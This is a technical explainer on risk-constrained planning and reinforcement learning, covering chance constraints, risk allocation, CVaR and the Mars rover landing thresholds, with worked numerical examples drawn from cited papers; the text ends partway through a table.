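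The full algorithm, Vulcan, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and spends more samples on actions that have looked good so far. When a history fails the test, Vulcan deletes the action that led to it. Ayton and Williams tried the method on a game with three gambling machines, where each play has a 0.05% to 0.15% chance of ending the game. With a limit of 0.002x, an exhaustive version of the search, whose policy Vulcan converges to, lost between 0% and 3.3% of the best achievable reward in games of two to eight plays. When they varied the slope of the limit in a four-play game, the loss exceeded 6% only in a few narrow ranges of the slope.

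The exhaustive version was also much faster than exact methods. With six plays, it was about 600 times faster than an integer program that finds the best deterministic policy, and more than 50 times faster than a linear program that could randomise and that merged identical states. It was faster than RAO*, a search that relies on estimates of future reward and risk, only in larger problems. RAO* was about twice as fast with up to seven plays. With ten plays and a fixed limit of 1.25%, RAO* took 3,516 seconds, while Vulcan returned complete policies after 310 seconds, with an average loss of 1.2%.

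In a simulated exploration task with about 3.5 × 10^13 possible histories, Vulcan found a policy in three minutes. The problem is too large to solve exactly, so nobody knows how close this policy is to the best one. When the search stops early, the guarantee also covers only the futures that it has explored. A limit tied to total reward can also let the vehicle take more risk late in a run because of rewards it collected earlier. The vehicle sometimes went through a narrow gap between obstacles because it had already collected valuable samples, even though it found little of value in the gap.

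### Penalising only the runs that exceed a budget

Some costs build up during a run, as when a robot crosses several pits or spends many steps in a hot area. The designer may then set a budget and limit the probability of exceeding it. An ordinary Lagrangian penalty can fail badly here because it penalizes every unit of cost, including those within the budget.

Suppose two policies earn equal reward under a cost budget of 4. The first always costs 4. The second costs nothing in 70% of runs and 10 in the other 30%, for an average of 3. With a penalty on every unit of cost, the second policy scores higher on average, even though it exceeds the budget in 30% of runs, and a larger penalty widens the gap.

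In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) penalise only the runs that go over budget. The agent has to know its total cost so far, so they add that total to its state, a technique called state augmentation. When the total first exceeds the budget, the agent receives a penalty of λ times the total, and after that λ times each further cost. In the two-policy example, the policy that always costs 4 receives no penalty and the other receives an average penalty of 3λ, so the agent stays within the budget.

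An earlier version of the work, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), proves that a large enough λ meets any limit δ on the probability of going over budget. Let R* be the highest average reward with no limit, and R₀ the highest average reward of any policy that never exceeds the budget. The best policy under the penalty must score at least R₀, because a policy that never goes over budget is still available and incurs no penalty. Its reward before penalties can't exceed R*, so its average penalty is at most R* − R₀. Each run over a budget of c_max has a penalty of more than λ·c_max. The probability of such a run is therefore at most (R* − R₀)/(λ·c_max), and the limit holds if

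λ ≥ (R* − R₀)/(δ·c_max).

The proof assumes that some policy never exceeds the budget, which execution noise can make false.

The method also doesn't help with the three routes. If an entry counts as 1 against the budget and ends the run, every entry exceeds a budget below 1, and the penalty is λ per entry, as before. The same reasoning gives a sufficient penalty of 10/0.015, or about 667, at which the agent takes the safe route and earns nothing. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with a modified penalty, every λ gives the best policy for some limit on the probability of going over budget, but that limit depends on λ and may not be the one the designer wanted. On the three routes, every penalty below 500 gives the best single route for a 2% limit, every penalty above 500 gives the best one for a zero limit, and no penalty gives the best one for a 1.5% limit.

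The paper's small example has the same jump. Two routes have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and a third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The average cost may be at most 4, and the agent must take each route at least 10% of the time. The paper's method meets the limit at λ = 1.1, and the Lagrangian meets it at λ = 2.6. At those values, the agent takes the third route 80% of the time under either method, for an average reward of 4. (The paper gives the average cost as 3.8, but it works out to 3.4.) Taking the third route only half the time would bring the average cost to exactly 4 and earn 5.5, but raising either penalty skips that policy. The example also contradicts the paper's claim that only the new penalty can guarantee a permitted policy when raised far enough, because a large Lagrangian penalty also does so for a limit on average cost.

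Jiang and colleagues added the penalty to two standard learning algorithms, DQN and SAC, and tested the resulting Safe DQN and Safe SAC. One test used an 8-by-8 grid with pits that each added between 1 and 1.5 to the cost. The average cost was limited to 2, and each chosen action had a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one. Both algorithms met the limit after about 1,000 episodes and earned similar rewards. A competing method earned more but incurred over twice the permitted cost, and another learned more slowly and never met the limit. In two simulated navigation tasks, Safe SAC earned the most reward of the methods that stayed within the limit.

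These results are averages over five runs, and they don't isolate the effect of the penalty in Safe SAC, which also estimates future costs and tries to exclude actions that would break the budget. Safe DQN relies on the penalty alone. The penalty also had to be chosen. Values of 1, 5 and 10 all worked in the grid, while 0.001 had almost no effect. During training, both algorithms lower λ by 5% whenever all recent episodes have stayed within the budget, down to a minimum. According to the 2023 version, the starting value and the minimum may need tuning for each task. Jiang and colleagues ran no experiments with a limit on the probability of going over budget, because they knew of no method to compare against.

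## What does a limit on the probability of violation permit?

A chance constraint fixes the margin in the aim-point task without any reference to a penalty. The best aim point is the closest one that brings the probability of landing in the region, Φ(−a/σ), down to δ:

a = zσ, where Φ(−z) = δ.

The number z is a quantile of the standard normal distribution, equal to 1.64 for a limit of 5%, 2.33 for 1%, 3.09 for 0.1% and 3.72 for 0.01%. The margin grows in proportion to the noise. Under a 1% limit it rises from 2.33 at σ = 1 to 9.31 at σ = 4, whereas the margin produced by a fixed penalty of 10 has fallen to zero by σ = 4.

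Other noise distributions have different quantiles. If the error is uniform between −u and u, a 1% limit requires a margin of 0.98u. Where no formula exists, a designer can estimate the quantile from simulated runs, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as the simulation. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train spacecraft controllers.

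### Limits per step and limits per run

A designer can limit the probability of violation at each step or over the whole run. Suppose the agent makes ten landings beside the edge, each with an independent error. Under a limit of 1% per step, it keeps a margin of 2.33σ at every landing, and the probability of at least one violation over the run is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. A joint limit of 1% would cap the violation probability p of the whole run at 1%, about a tenth as much.

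A per-step limit also ignores how long the agent stays near the edge. An agent that spends 1,000 steps there meets the limit as easily as one that passes in ten, even though the first is almost certain to enter the region at some point. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) argues that a joint limit is generally more meaningful for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. Designers of systems that run indefinitely often use per-step limits because, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero, so no policy could meet a joint limit.

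The joint probability is hard to calculate, since it depends on how violations at different steps are related. Boole's inequality gives an upper bound from the per-step probabilities alone. A run that enters the region has at least one violating step, and any other run has none. The average number of violating steps is therefore at least as large as the share of runs that enter:

p ≤ q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N,

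where q_k is the probability that the agent is in the region at step k. If the per-step limits add up to δ, the joint limit holds too. For ten steps and a total of 1%, the designer can allow 0.1% a step, which requires a margin of 3.09σ instead of 2.33σ.

With independent errors, this wider margin gives a violation probability of 1 − 0.999^10, or 0.996%, so the bound is almost exact. But if the error is the same at every step of a run, as it might be with a badly calibrated steering system, the agent violates at all ten steps or at none. Then p is only 0.1%, and a margin of 2.33σ would have been enough. Many systems lie between these extremes, because an agent that has drifted over the edge at one step is likely to be there at the next. Schmid and colleagues call the bound conservative, especially over long runs, and *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023)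 attributes this to the neglect of correlations.

### Spending the allowance where it saves most

The per-step limits don't have to be equal. Suppose a run passes two edges, with σ = 1 at each and a joint limit of 1%. Each unit of margin adds 1 unit of travel at the first edge but 9 at the second, where keeping away requires a long detour. An equal split of 0.5% each requires a margin of 2.58 at both edges and adds 25.8 units of travel. The best split allows 0.08% at the first edge and 0.92% at the second, which gives margins of 3.16 and 2.36 and reduces the added travel to 24.4. At this split, a little more risk would save the same amount of travel at either edge, so shifting risk between them would not reduce the total further.

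Choosing the split in this way is called risk allocation. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) traces the idea to work by Ono and Williams in 2008 and compares it to dividing a limited resource among competing uses. The method is still used in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly replans over a short horizon. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the same inequality to divide a joint limit among individual constraints.

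### Dynamic programming inside a search

Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and needs an objective that adds up over the steps. A joint violation probability doesn't add up in this way, because a second violation in the same run leaves it unchanged. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, replaced the probability with Boole's bound. Their indicator I_k is 1 if the agent is in the penalty region at step k and 0 otherwise, and they require

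E[I₁ + I₂ + … + I_N] ≤ δ.

Any policy that meets this requirement also meets the joint limit. Because the requirement limits an expected total, the task becomes a constrained MDP, and a multiplier λ turns the limit into a penalty for each step inside the region.

For a given λ, one backward pass finds the policy with the lowest average cost, including penalties. A second pass calculates r, that policy's average number of violating steps. If r is above δ, λ has to rise. The algorithm keeps two values of λ, a lower one whose policy breaks the limit and a higher one whose policy meets it. It narrows the gap between them with Brent's method, a standard way of finding where a function crosses zero, and then returns the policy for the higher value. The search usually takes 10 to 30 rounds.

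The algorithm begins with two checks. It tests whether the policy that would be optimal without the limit already meets it, and it reports that the task is infeasible if the lowest achievable r is above δ. Because the second check uses r instead of p, it can reject a task that some policy could perform within the limit.

The designer doesn't need a separate step to divide the allowance. The multiplier λ weights risk equally everywhere, so the policy accepts added risk wherever this lowers the objective by more than λ times the added risk. The final policy's objective is at most λ(δ − r) above that of the best policy that meets the same requirement, so the designer can tell how much improvement the search may have missed.

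Ono and colleagues say that an explicit bound on the probability of failure is desirable for most space missions. NASA Tech Briefs (2013) notes in a short account of the algorithm that an arbitrary penalty can't provide one.

### Experiments with routes and landings

In the first experiment, an agent crossed a 100-by-100 grid in 50 steps, with normally distributed noise on every move. On one map, the planned path went through a narrow gap between obstacles under a 10% limit, and through a wider gap under limits of 1% and 0.1%. A 0.01% limit led to a longer path still. Over 100 maps with randomly placed obstacles, the average planned path was 82.6 units long at 1%, 86.7 at 0.1% and 87.2 at 0.01%. Average solution times were between 12 and 17 seconds. The average cost hardly changed, but almost all of it came from a penalty for finishing anywhere except the exact goal cell, so it is a poor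 measure of how much performance was lost to the stricter limits.

Ono and colleagues also measured how much of the allowance went unused on one of the maps.

| Limit δ | Violations allowed in 10,000 runs | Bound on violations (10,000 × r) | Violations in 10,000 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 870 | 805 |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 81 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 6 |

The bound differs from the allowed number because the search stops within a tolerance and can't always find a λ that uses the whole allowance. Boole's inequality causes the gap between the bound and the simulated number. Ono and colleagues call the overall loss moderate, which fits the first two rows, but the six violations in the last row are too few to show how tight the bound is there.

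The second experiment involved planning a Mars landing on 2 km by 2 km of real terrain, with four million possible positions. The lander could correct its course three times, by up to 3,000, 20 and 6 metres. Each correction had a random error, with three standard deviations equal to 500, 10 and 2 metres respectively. Steep slopes and rocks formed the penalty region, and the aim was to minimise the distance the rover would then have to drive to visit a set number of scientific targets.

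| Limit δ | Average drive | Bound r | Final λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 637.81 m | 0.990% | 725 m |
| 0.1% | 644.82 m | 0.016% | 801 m |
| 0.01% | 645.54 m | 0.0094% | 911 m |

Making the limit a hundred times stricter added less than 8 metres to the drive. Most of the increase came between 1% and 0.1%, when the best aim point moved from scientific target D to target E, which has fewer obstacles around it. The risk fell in a single jump, and no multiplier gave a risk close to 0.1%, so the policy used only a sixth of its allowance. The three-route example in the previous section showed the same kind of gap, but here the loss was small, at most λ(δ − r) = 801 × 0.00084 = 0.67 metres.

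In 40 further trials with random scientific targets and a limit of 0.1%, the search averaged 16 rounds and 188 seconds. Ono and colleagues also simplified the landing to a single correction so they could check all four million aim points. The algorithm found the exact optimum in 24 of 100 trials, and in the others its loss stayed within the calculated bound.

In a simulated Moon landing with a 10% limit on the probability of violation, the planner also chose the trajectory from Earth. Slower trajectories can arrive at a steeper angle, which shrinks the area where the lander may come down. With ten days for the journey, the best angle was 40° and the average drive was 676.5 metres. With 100 days, an angle of 73° became available and the average drive fell to 648.5 metres. The greater accuracy improved the objective only by shortening the drive, since the objective does not reward reducing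 the risk further below 10%.

### The thresholds for Spirit and Opportunity

NASA had already used probability limits when it landed the rovers Spirit and Opportunity on Mars in January 2004. According to Ono and colleagues, ground operators decided whether to correct each spacecraft's course by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. Knocke, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, who worked on the landings, explain in *Mars Exploration Rovers Landing Dispersion Analysis* that this check was one of several factors in the decision.

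For each type of terrain, the engineers multiplied the estimated chance of landing on it by the chance that a landing there would stay within the lander's specifications. For Spirit, the chance of staying within specifications was 97.6% on the plains, 89.4% on rougher "etched" ground and 0% in areas the team marked as not survivable. The team then added up the products for all terrain types and compared the total with the threshold. The final estimate before entry was 97% for Spirit and 99% for Opportunity, so both landings were well inside their limits.

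### A limit ignores how bad a violation is

An indicator is 1 for any violation, whether the agent clips a flowerbed or drives off a cliff. Risk allocation can therefore assign most of the allowed violation probability to the more severe violation. If the first edge in the two-edge example borders a flowerbed and the second is a cliff, the agent still assigns 92% of that probability to the cliff, because keeping extra distance there reduces performance most.

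Designers can set a separate limit for each region. A limit of 0.001% at the cliff would require a margin of 4.26σ there, whatever the agent does at the flowerbed. Someone would still have to decide how much stricter the cliff's limit should be, which is part of the problem the limit was meant to avoid, but they wouldn't have to set a penalty for the fall. The terrain calculation for Spirit is another partial answer, because it weights a landing on rough ground by its probability of failure instead of treating it as a certain failure. A limit on CVaR is a stricter substitute that also accounts for the size of the loss.

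The objection is weaker when all violations are about equally bad. For example, if a planetary lander comes down on a boulder, the mission is probably over, whichever boulder it hits.

### Risk below the limit earns nothing

Under a 1% limit, the agent in the aim-point task stops at a margin of 2.33σ. It would not add another unit of margin even if that required only a thousandth of a unit of extra travel, because the objective includes no benefit from the extra margin.

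In the Mars experiment, with the limit set at 1%, the planner aimed near target D, at a risk of 0.99%. Target E would have required another 7 metres of driving but cut the risk to 0.016%. The final multiplier of 725 metres means the planner chose as if a failed landing were no worse than 725 metres of extra driving, though losing a rover is surely far worse than that. A designer who had set the penalty for a failed landing close to the rover's real value would have chosen E without needing a limit.

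One remedy is to use both rules and minimise E[C] + K·p subject to p ≤ δ. In the aim-point task, the best margin is then the larger of the two that the rules would give separately. With K = 100 and δ = 1%, the penalty sets the margin at σ = 1, where it gives 2.72 and the limit gives 2.33. At σ = 4 the limit sets the margin, giving 9.31 compared with 8.58 for the penalty. The penalty makes the agent avoid risk when doing so adds little to E[C], and the limit prevents it from giving up on avoidance when its control gets worse.

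People can also treat a limit as a minimum standard and keep looking for improvements. Knocke and colleagues report that the team moved Spirit's target by about 2 km in July 2003, after new calculations of where the landing hazards were lowest. A planner that minimises driving distance subject to a 91% threshold would not have made that change for safety alone if the original target already met the threshold.

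### After a violation or a stroke of luck

A joint limit applies to the average over all runs, calculated at the start, so it may permit behaviour partway through a run that few designers would accept. Suppose a delivery robot has a joint limit of 1% over two stages. It first crosses a wet ramp, where it slips into the penalty region in 0.2% of runs whatever it does. Its options in the second stage depend on where it leaves the ramp.

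| Position after the ramp | Share of runs | Best action in the second stage | Chance of entry in that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the region | 0.2% | Leave, then cut back through it, saving 5 | 100% |
| Beside a shortcut | 10% | Take the shortcut, saving 5 | 8% |
| On the open side | 89.8% | Take the only route | 0% |

The violation probability is 0.2% + 10% × 8% = 1%, exactly the limit, so the best policy takes both savings. A robot that has already violated can go through the region again without raising this probability, because its run already counts as a violation. A robot that happens to come out beside the shortcut accepts a risk eight times the overall limit, which is permitted because the runs on the open side leave part of the limit unused.

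This behaviour comes from the objective, not from a poor algorithm. Schmid and colleagues calculate exact solutions by adding a binary variable to the state. The variable starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 at the first violation. Dynamic programming can then reward a run once for staying safe throughout, without using Boole's inequality. (Some tasks also need a random choice between two policies at the start.) Once the variable is 0, the safety reward is no longer available, so the policy minimises cost alone. They warn that optimal policies may be "controversial" for many applications, because when every safe action has a high cost, the policy may choose an action that is likely to cause a violation. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) and *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) also solve problems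 with joint limits by adding to the state.

The sum of indicators does better after a violation because it also counts every later one. Cutting back through the region raises the average number of entries on the delivery robot's run from 1% to 1.2%, which breaks the limit. The correction that loses least is to stop cutting back, which loses an average of 0.01 a run, while giving up the shortcut would lose 0.5. Ono and colleagues adopted the sum for a different reason, to make the calculation possible.

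### Remedies for risky behaviour partway through

The simplest way to deal with behaviour after a violation is to end the run there. Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram did this in an earlier model of a Mars landing, in *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach to the Architectural Analysis*. They included a failure state that the lander can never leave and capped the probability of finishing in it. Ending the run is a reasonable way to model a crash, but if a robot drove over a flowerbed and still had a parcel to deliver, the policy would have no instructions for the rest of the journey.

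A second remedy is to add the remaining allowance to the state. If an agent has an allowance of δ and takes a step with risk q, the runs that survive can afford an average risk of

(δ − q)/(1 − q)

from then on. After the ramp, that is 0.8/99.8, or about 0.80%. Without this record, an agent that replans after every step might start each time with a fresh 1%, and ten such steps could add up to 9.6%. But the record doesn't stop the agent from dividing what is left unevenly. The delivery robot can still assign 8% to the runs beside the shortcut and nothing to the others, which averages 0.80%.

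To rule out the shortcut, the designer has to apply the 1% limit again after the ramp. The robot then takes the longer way, its average travel cost rises by 0.5 a run, and the overall violation probability falls to 0.2%. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* calls the behaviour that such limits prevent "stochastic self-destruction". In its example, the limit on expected cost is 5. If the agent happens to incur no cost in the first stage, the optimal policy then takes an action with an expected cost of 8, although another action would stay within 5. Replanning at that point corrects the choice, but an agent that expected to replan would have done better with a different first action. The original plan therefore has to include the limits on later stages.

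Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2024), in *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions*, limit the risk of losing a solar-powered rover throughout its planned route. Random faults can delay the rover in the dark until its battery runs out. The planner works backwards from the end of the route and discards any state from which the risk of loss is above the limit (2% in their first test). After each fault it plans again with the same limit, and if it finds no acceptable route, the rover heads for safety.

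Applying the same limit each time the rover replans doesn't by itself keep the total risk within that limit. The first plan's risk estimate assumes that the rover will head for safety after its first fault. Suppose the rover has a 10% chance of a bad fault and a 90% chance of a mild one. The safest course has a 10% risk after a bad fault and a 0.5% risk after a mild one. The estimate is then 1.45%, which is within the 2% limit, so the plan passes. But if the rover replans after a mild fault and takes the full 2% risk allowed, the total rises to 2.8%. Lamarre and colleagues use simulated trials with random faults to test whether their method respects the overall limit. A planner that has to guarantee the total in advance needs to include the remaining risk allowance in its state, as well as apply the limit at each stage.

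## What does CVaR do near a penalty region?

Near a region with a fixed penalty, an agent that minimises CVaR usually behaves as if the penalty were 1/α times as large, so it keeps a wider margin than an agent that minimises average loss. But once the chance of entering the region reaches α, raising that chance further does not increase the penalty's contribution to CVaR. If avoiding the region adds enough loss in other ways, the CVaR agent then goes closer to it than the other agent would.

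### VaR, CVaR and the formula that links them

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the lowest cost that a run exceeds with probability at most α. Meggendorfer's example has costs of 2, 5, 7, 8 and 9, with probabilities of 20%, 35%, 25%, 5% and 15%. VaR at 40% is 7, because 20% of outcomes cost more than 7 and 45% cost more than 5. CVaR at 40%, the average cost over the worst 40% of outcomes, is 7.875.

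VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond that level are. Of the four routes, A and B both have a VaR of zero at 5%, although B's penalty is 1000 and A's is 10. In the aim-point task with σ = 1, an agent that minimises VaR at 5% stops at a margin of 1.64 whether K is 10 or 1000, just as it would under a 5% chance constraint.

VaR can also be higher for two risks combined than the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose each of two independent trips has a 4% chance of a penalty of 10. VaR at 5% is zero for each trip but 10 for the pair, because the chance of at least one penalty is 7.8%. CVaR at the same level is 8 for each trip and 10.3 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 16. The CVaR of combined risks never exceeds the sum of their separate CVaRs. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) lists this property among the four conditions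 for a "coherent" risk measure, all of which CVaR meets.

The formula for CVaR given earlier, the minimum over z of z + E[max(Z − z, 0)]/α, comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999). It gives CVaR without requiring VaR first. Raising z by one unit adds 1 to the first term and takes P(Z > z)/α off the second. Raising z therefore lowers the total as long as more than a fraction α of outcomes exceed z, so the minimum is at VaR. In Meggendorfer's example the expression is 8.125 at z = 5, 7.875 at z = 7 and 8.375 at z = 8, so the formula correctly gives a CVaR of 7.875 and a VaR of 7.

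A planner can minimise over z and its own decision at the same time. Rockafellar and Uryasev applied this to investment portfolios. With sampled returns, the task becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

### A fixed penalty counts 1/α times

In the aim-point task a run costs a if the agent lands outside the region and a + K if it lands inside. As on the four routes, the worst fraction α of runs contains every entry while the violation probability p is below α, so

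CVaR_α = a + (K/α) p.

This is the expected-penalty objective with K/α in place of K. At K = 10 and α = 5%, the agent acts as if the penalty were 200. With σ = 1, this larger effective penalty raises the agent's margin from 1.66 to 2.96 and lowers its violation probability from 4.8% to 0.15%.

| Noise σ | Margin, expected penalty | Violation probability | Margin, CVaR at 5% | Violation probability |
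|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.66 | 4.8% | 2.96 | 0.15% |
| 2 | 2.35 | 12.0% | 5.43 | 0.33% |
| 3 | 2.27 | 22.5% | 7.68 | 0.52% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

While p stays below α, a designer could get the same behaviour by multiplying K by 20 and minimising the average, so CVaR only offers a different way to choose the multiplier. The last row of the table shows where this equivalence ends.

### Where further risk costs nothing

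Once p reaches α, every run in the worst fraction has entered the region, so CVaR is a + K and stays there as p rises further. Route A's CVaR at 5% is 10 when its chance of entry is 5%, and would still be 10 if that chance were 90%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, treat the general case, in which a single cost can have a large probability. CVaR "splits" such a block of outcomes, counting only the part that fits in the worst fraction. If the highest possible cost has a probability of at least α, CVaR equals that cost.

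This can reverse the usual order of the two agents. Suppose K is only 2.8, with σ = 1 and α = 5%.

| Margin | Violation probability | Average total cost | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 0.47 | 32% | 1.36 | 3.27 |
| 2.49 | 0.6% | 2.51 | 2.85 |

The expected-penalty agent keeps a margin of 0.47 because that distance reduces the expected penalty by slightly more than it adds in travel. The same margin doesn't help the CVaR agent, whose penalty term starts to fall only beyond a margin of 1.64, where the probability p of landing in the region drops below 5%. Extending the margin to 2.49 does reduce the penalty term, but no margin can save more than one full penalty of 2.8, and this one adds nearly that much in travel. The CVaR agent therefore aims for the edge and lands in the region half the time.

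With σ = 1, this reversal occurs for K between 2.51 and about 2.85. At the top of that range, the CVaR agent's margin jumps from zero to 2.5. A smaller α, which designers choose to make an agent more cautious, widens the range. At α = 1%, the agent aims for the edge until K reaches about 3.43. So when K = 3, lowering α from 5% to 1% removes the agent's margin.

More noise has the same effect as a smaller penalty. With K at 10 and α at 5%, the CVaR agent's margin grows to about 8.8 as σ approaches 3.5, then drops abruptly to zero. The expected-penalty agent's margin shrinks gradually and reaches zero later, at σ = 3.99. A cap on the violation probability p would keep the margin from falling to zero under either objective.

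### Harm that grows with depth

The reversal depends on a fixed penalty. Suppose instead that the agent incurs a penalty of k for each unit of depth inside the region, which earlier gave the expected-penalty agent a violation probability of 1/k. Moving outward now makes every landing in the worst fraction shallower, even when all of them are inside. If k is above 1, each such unit of margin saves more than it costs, so the CVaR agent always moves at least far enough out to bring p down to α. Beyond that point the 1/α multiplier applies, and the best margin gives

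p = α/k.

With k = 10 and α = 5%, the agent accepts a 0.5% chance of entry and keeps a margin of 2.58σ at any noise level, compared with 1.28σ under the expected penalty. CVaR is better suited to this kind of harm because it depends on how severe the outcomes in the worst fraction α are.

### Using CVaR in place of a chance constraint

A designer can also put the limit on CVaR and leave the penalty out. Let Y be the signed depth of a landing, positive inside the region and negative outside, so that a landing 2 units clear of the edge has Y = −2. A chance constraint of 1% requires that Y exceed 0 in at most 1% of landings. The CVaR version requires that the average of Y over the worst 1% of landings be at most 0. (The sign matters. If every landing outside counted as zero, the average could be 0 only if the agent never entered, which no finite margin ensures with normal noise.)

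For normal noise, VaR and CVaR are fixed multiples of σ (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999). At the 1% level the multiples are 2.33 and 2.67, so a CVaR limit requires a margin of 2.67σ from the penalty region, and the true violation probability is 0.38%.

| Limit | Margin, chance constraint | Margin, CVaR limit | True violation probability under the CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64σ | 2.06σ | 2.0% |
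| 1% | 2.33σ | 2.67σ | 0.38% |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 3.37σ | 0.038% |
| 0.01% | 3.72σ | 3.96σ | 0.0038% |

A designer might accept a rule that is stricter than necessary because it is easier to compute with. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, point out that even a simple chance constraint can permit a non-convex set of decisions, in which two decisions can be allowed while a compromise between them is not. Optimising over such a set is hard, so they looked for convex conditions that guarantee the chance constraint, which they called convex conservative approximations.

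Their argument replaces the yes-or-no count of violations with a ramp. For any width t > 0, the quantity

max(1 + Y/t, 0)

is never negative, and it is greater than 1 whenever Y is above 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as the violation probability. If the average is at most δ for some t, the chance constraint holds. Multiplying by t/δ and writing z for −t turns this condition into

z + E[max(Y − z, 0)]/δ ≤ 0,

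which is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, set to at most 0.

In the aim-point task at 1%, the best ramp is 0.34σ wide. A landing at the edge of the region counts as one violation, a landing 0.17σ outside counts as half, and a landing 0.34σ inside counts as two. The average count per landing is exactly 1%, though only 0.38% of landings are in the region. The extra margin comes from counting near misses and from counting deep entries more than once.

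Nemirovski and Shapiro show that this ramp gives the tightest bound of any function in the class they consider. But its average can be hard to calculate exactly, even for simple noise, so they developed a version that uses an exponential instead. In the aim-point task, with a 1% limit on violation probability, the exponential version requires a margin of 3.03σ, and the true violation probability is 0.12%.

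Convexity also requires depth to be a convex function of the decision. This holds for a straight edge, but not for an obstacle that the agent can pass on either side, because averaging a path on one side with a path on the other can give a path through the obstacle. The CVaR limit still guarantees the chance constraint there, but the planner loses the computational advantage of convexity.

Replacing the chance constraint with a CVaR constraint reduces performance by an amount that depends on the noise. With normal noise, the CVaR margin is 25% larger than the chance-constraint margin when the limit on violation probability is 5%, but only 6% larger when the limit is 0.01%. With heavier tails, the difference doesn't shrink. If the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x², the CVaR margin is twice the chance-constraint margin at every limit, and the true violation probability is a quarter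 of what the designer allowed. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) shows more generally that a single constant essentially determines how conservative the approximation is once the limit is small enough.

Stanford University's course slides *Chance constrained optimization* include a test with five variables and ten random constraints that all had to hold with 90% probability. The CVaR solution met them in 96% of 10,000 fresh samples and had an objective value of 3.60, where higher is better. A plan that ignored the randomness reached 7.98 but met the constraints only 3% of the time. The slides don't give the exact optimum at 90%, so it is unknown how much of the gap between the two values comes from the CVaR approximation. According to *Event Constrained Programming* (2025), CVaR approximations often give significantly worse objective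 values than exact formulations, which use an on-off variable for each scenario and take more computation.

The guarantee also weakens when the planner estimates CVaR from samples. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) warns that the sampled version may not be a safe approximation, because the samples can miss part of the tail.

*Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* (2026) makes the CVaR approximation less conservative by scaling each scenario separately. A positive factor doesn't change whether a scenario is a violation, but it changes how much that scenario adds to CVaR. In convex problems that meet certain conditions, the best factors recover the exact optimum of the chance-constrained problem. Finding them is then NP-hard, like the original problem, so no known algorithm solves every large instance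 in reasonable time.

### An adversary with a limited budget

For designers who don't fully trust their noise model, the 1/α multiplier can also be read as a limit on the model errors that CVaR guards against. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that the CVaR of a run's total cost equals the highest average cost an imagined adversary could cause by altering the transition probabilities. The adversary can multiply each probability by a factor of its choice, but the probabilities must still add up to 1 at each step, and the product of the factors along any run can't exceed 1/α.

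At α = 5%, the adversary's budget is 20. In the aim-point task with K = 10 and a margin of 2.96, the adversary raises the chance of entry from 0.15% to 3.1%, which raises the average cost to 3.27, the CVaR. Once the chance of entry reaches 5%, the adversary can make entry certain, so any further risk the agent takes makes no difference.

The adversary has to divide its budget across steps. Suppose an agent two cells from a cliff goes over only if two moves in a row slip, each with a probability of 10%, so the true risk is 1%. With a total budget of 20, the adversary can use a factor of 10 to make the first slip certain, leaving a factor of 2 to raise the second from 10% to 20%. The altered risk is 20%, or 20 times the true one. As Chow and colleagues put it, the worst can't happen at each step. Worst-case planning puts no limit on the adversary's budget.

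One experiment used a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles. Each move added a penalty of 1 and had a 5% chance of going to a random neighbouring cell. Hitting an obstacle added a penalty of 40 and ended the run. Lowering α made the planned routes slightly longer and reduced the collision probability.

They then shifted each obstacle by one cell with a probability of 50%, without telling the planner, and ran each policy 400 times over 20 altered maps. The policy that minimised average cost failed in more than 120 runs, and the policy that minimised CVaR at 11% failed in 5. On successful runs, the CVaR policy had an average cost of 18.9, against 18.1 for the average-cost policy. Because costs are discounted by 5% a step, this small difference corresponds to about ten extra moves on a trip of roughly fifty.

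The theorem doesn't explain all of this result. The imagined adversary changes the probabilities of moving between cells, whereas the experiment changed which cells carried the penalty. The CVaR policy did well because it kept a wider margin, and an expected-penalty agent with a larger K might have done the same. Chow and colleagues did not test such an agent.

### A bad start can make the agent bolder

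An agent that minimises the CVaR of total cost may need to know the run's cost so far. Suppose α is 10%, and a delay early in the run adds 10 to the cost in 5% of runs. The agent then chooses between a detour, which adds 3, and a shortcut, which adds nothing but has a 10% chance of entering a region with a penalty of 20.

| Action after a delay | Action without a delay | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|
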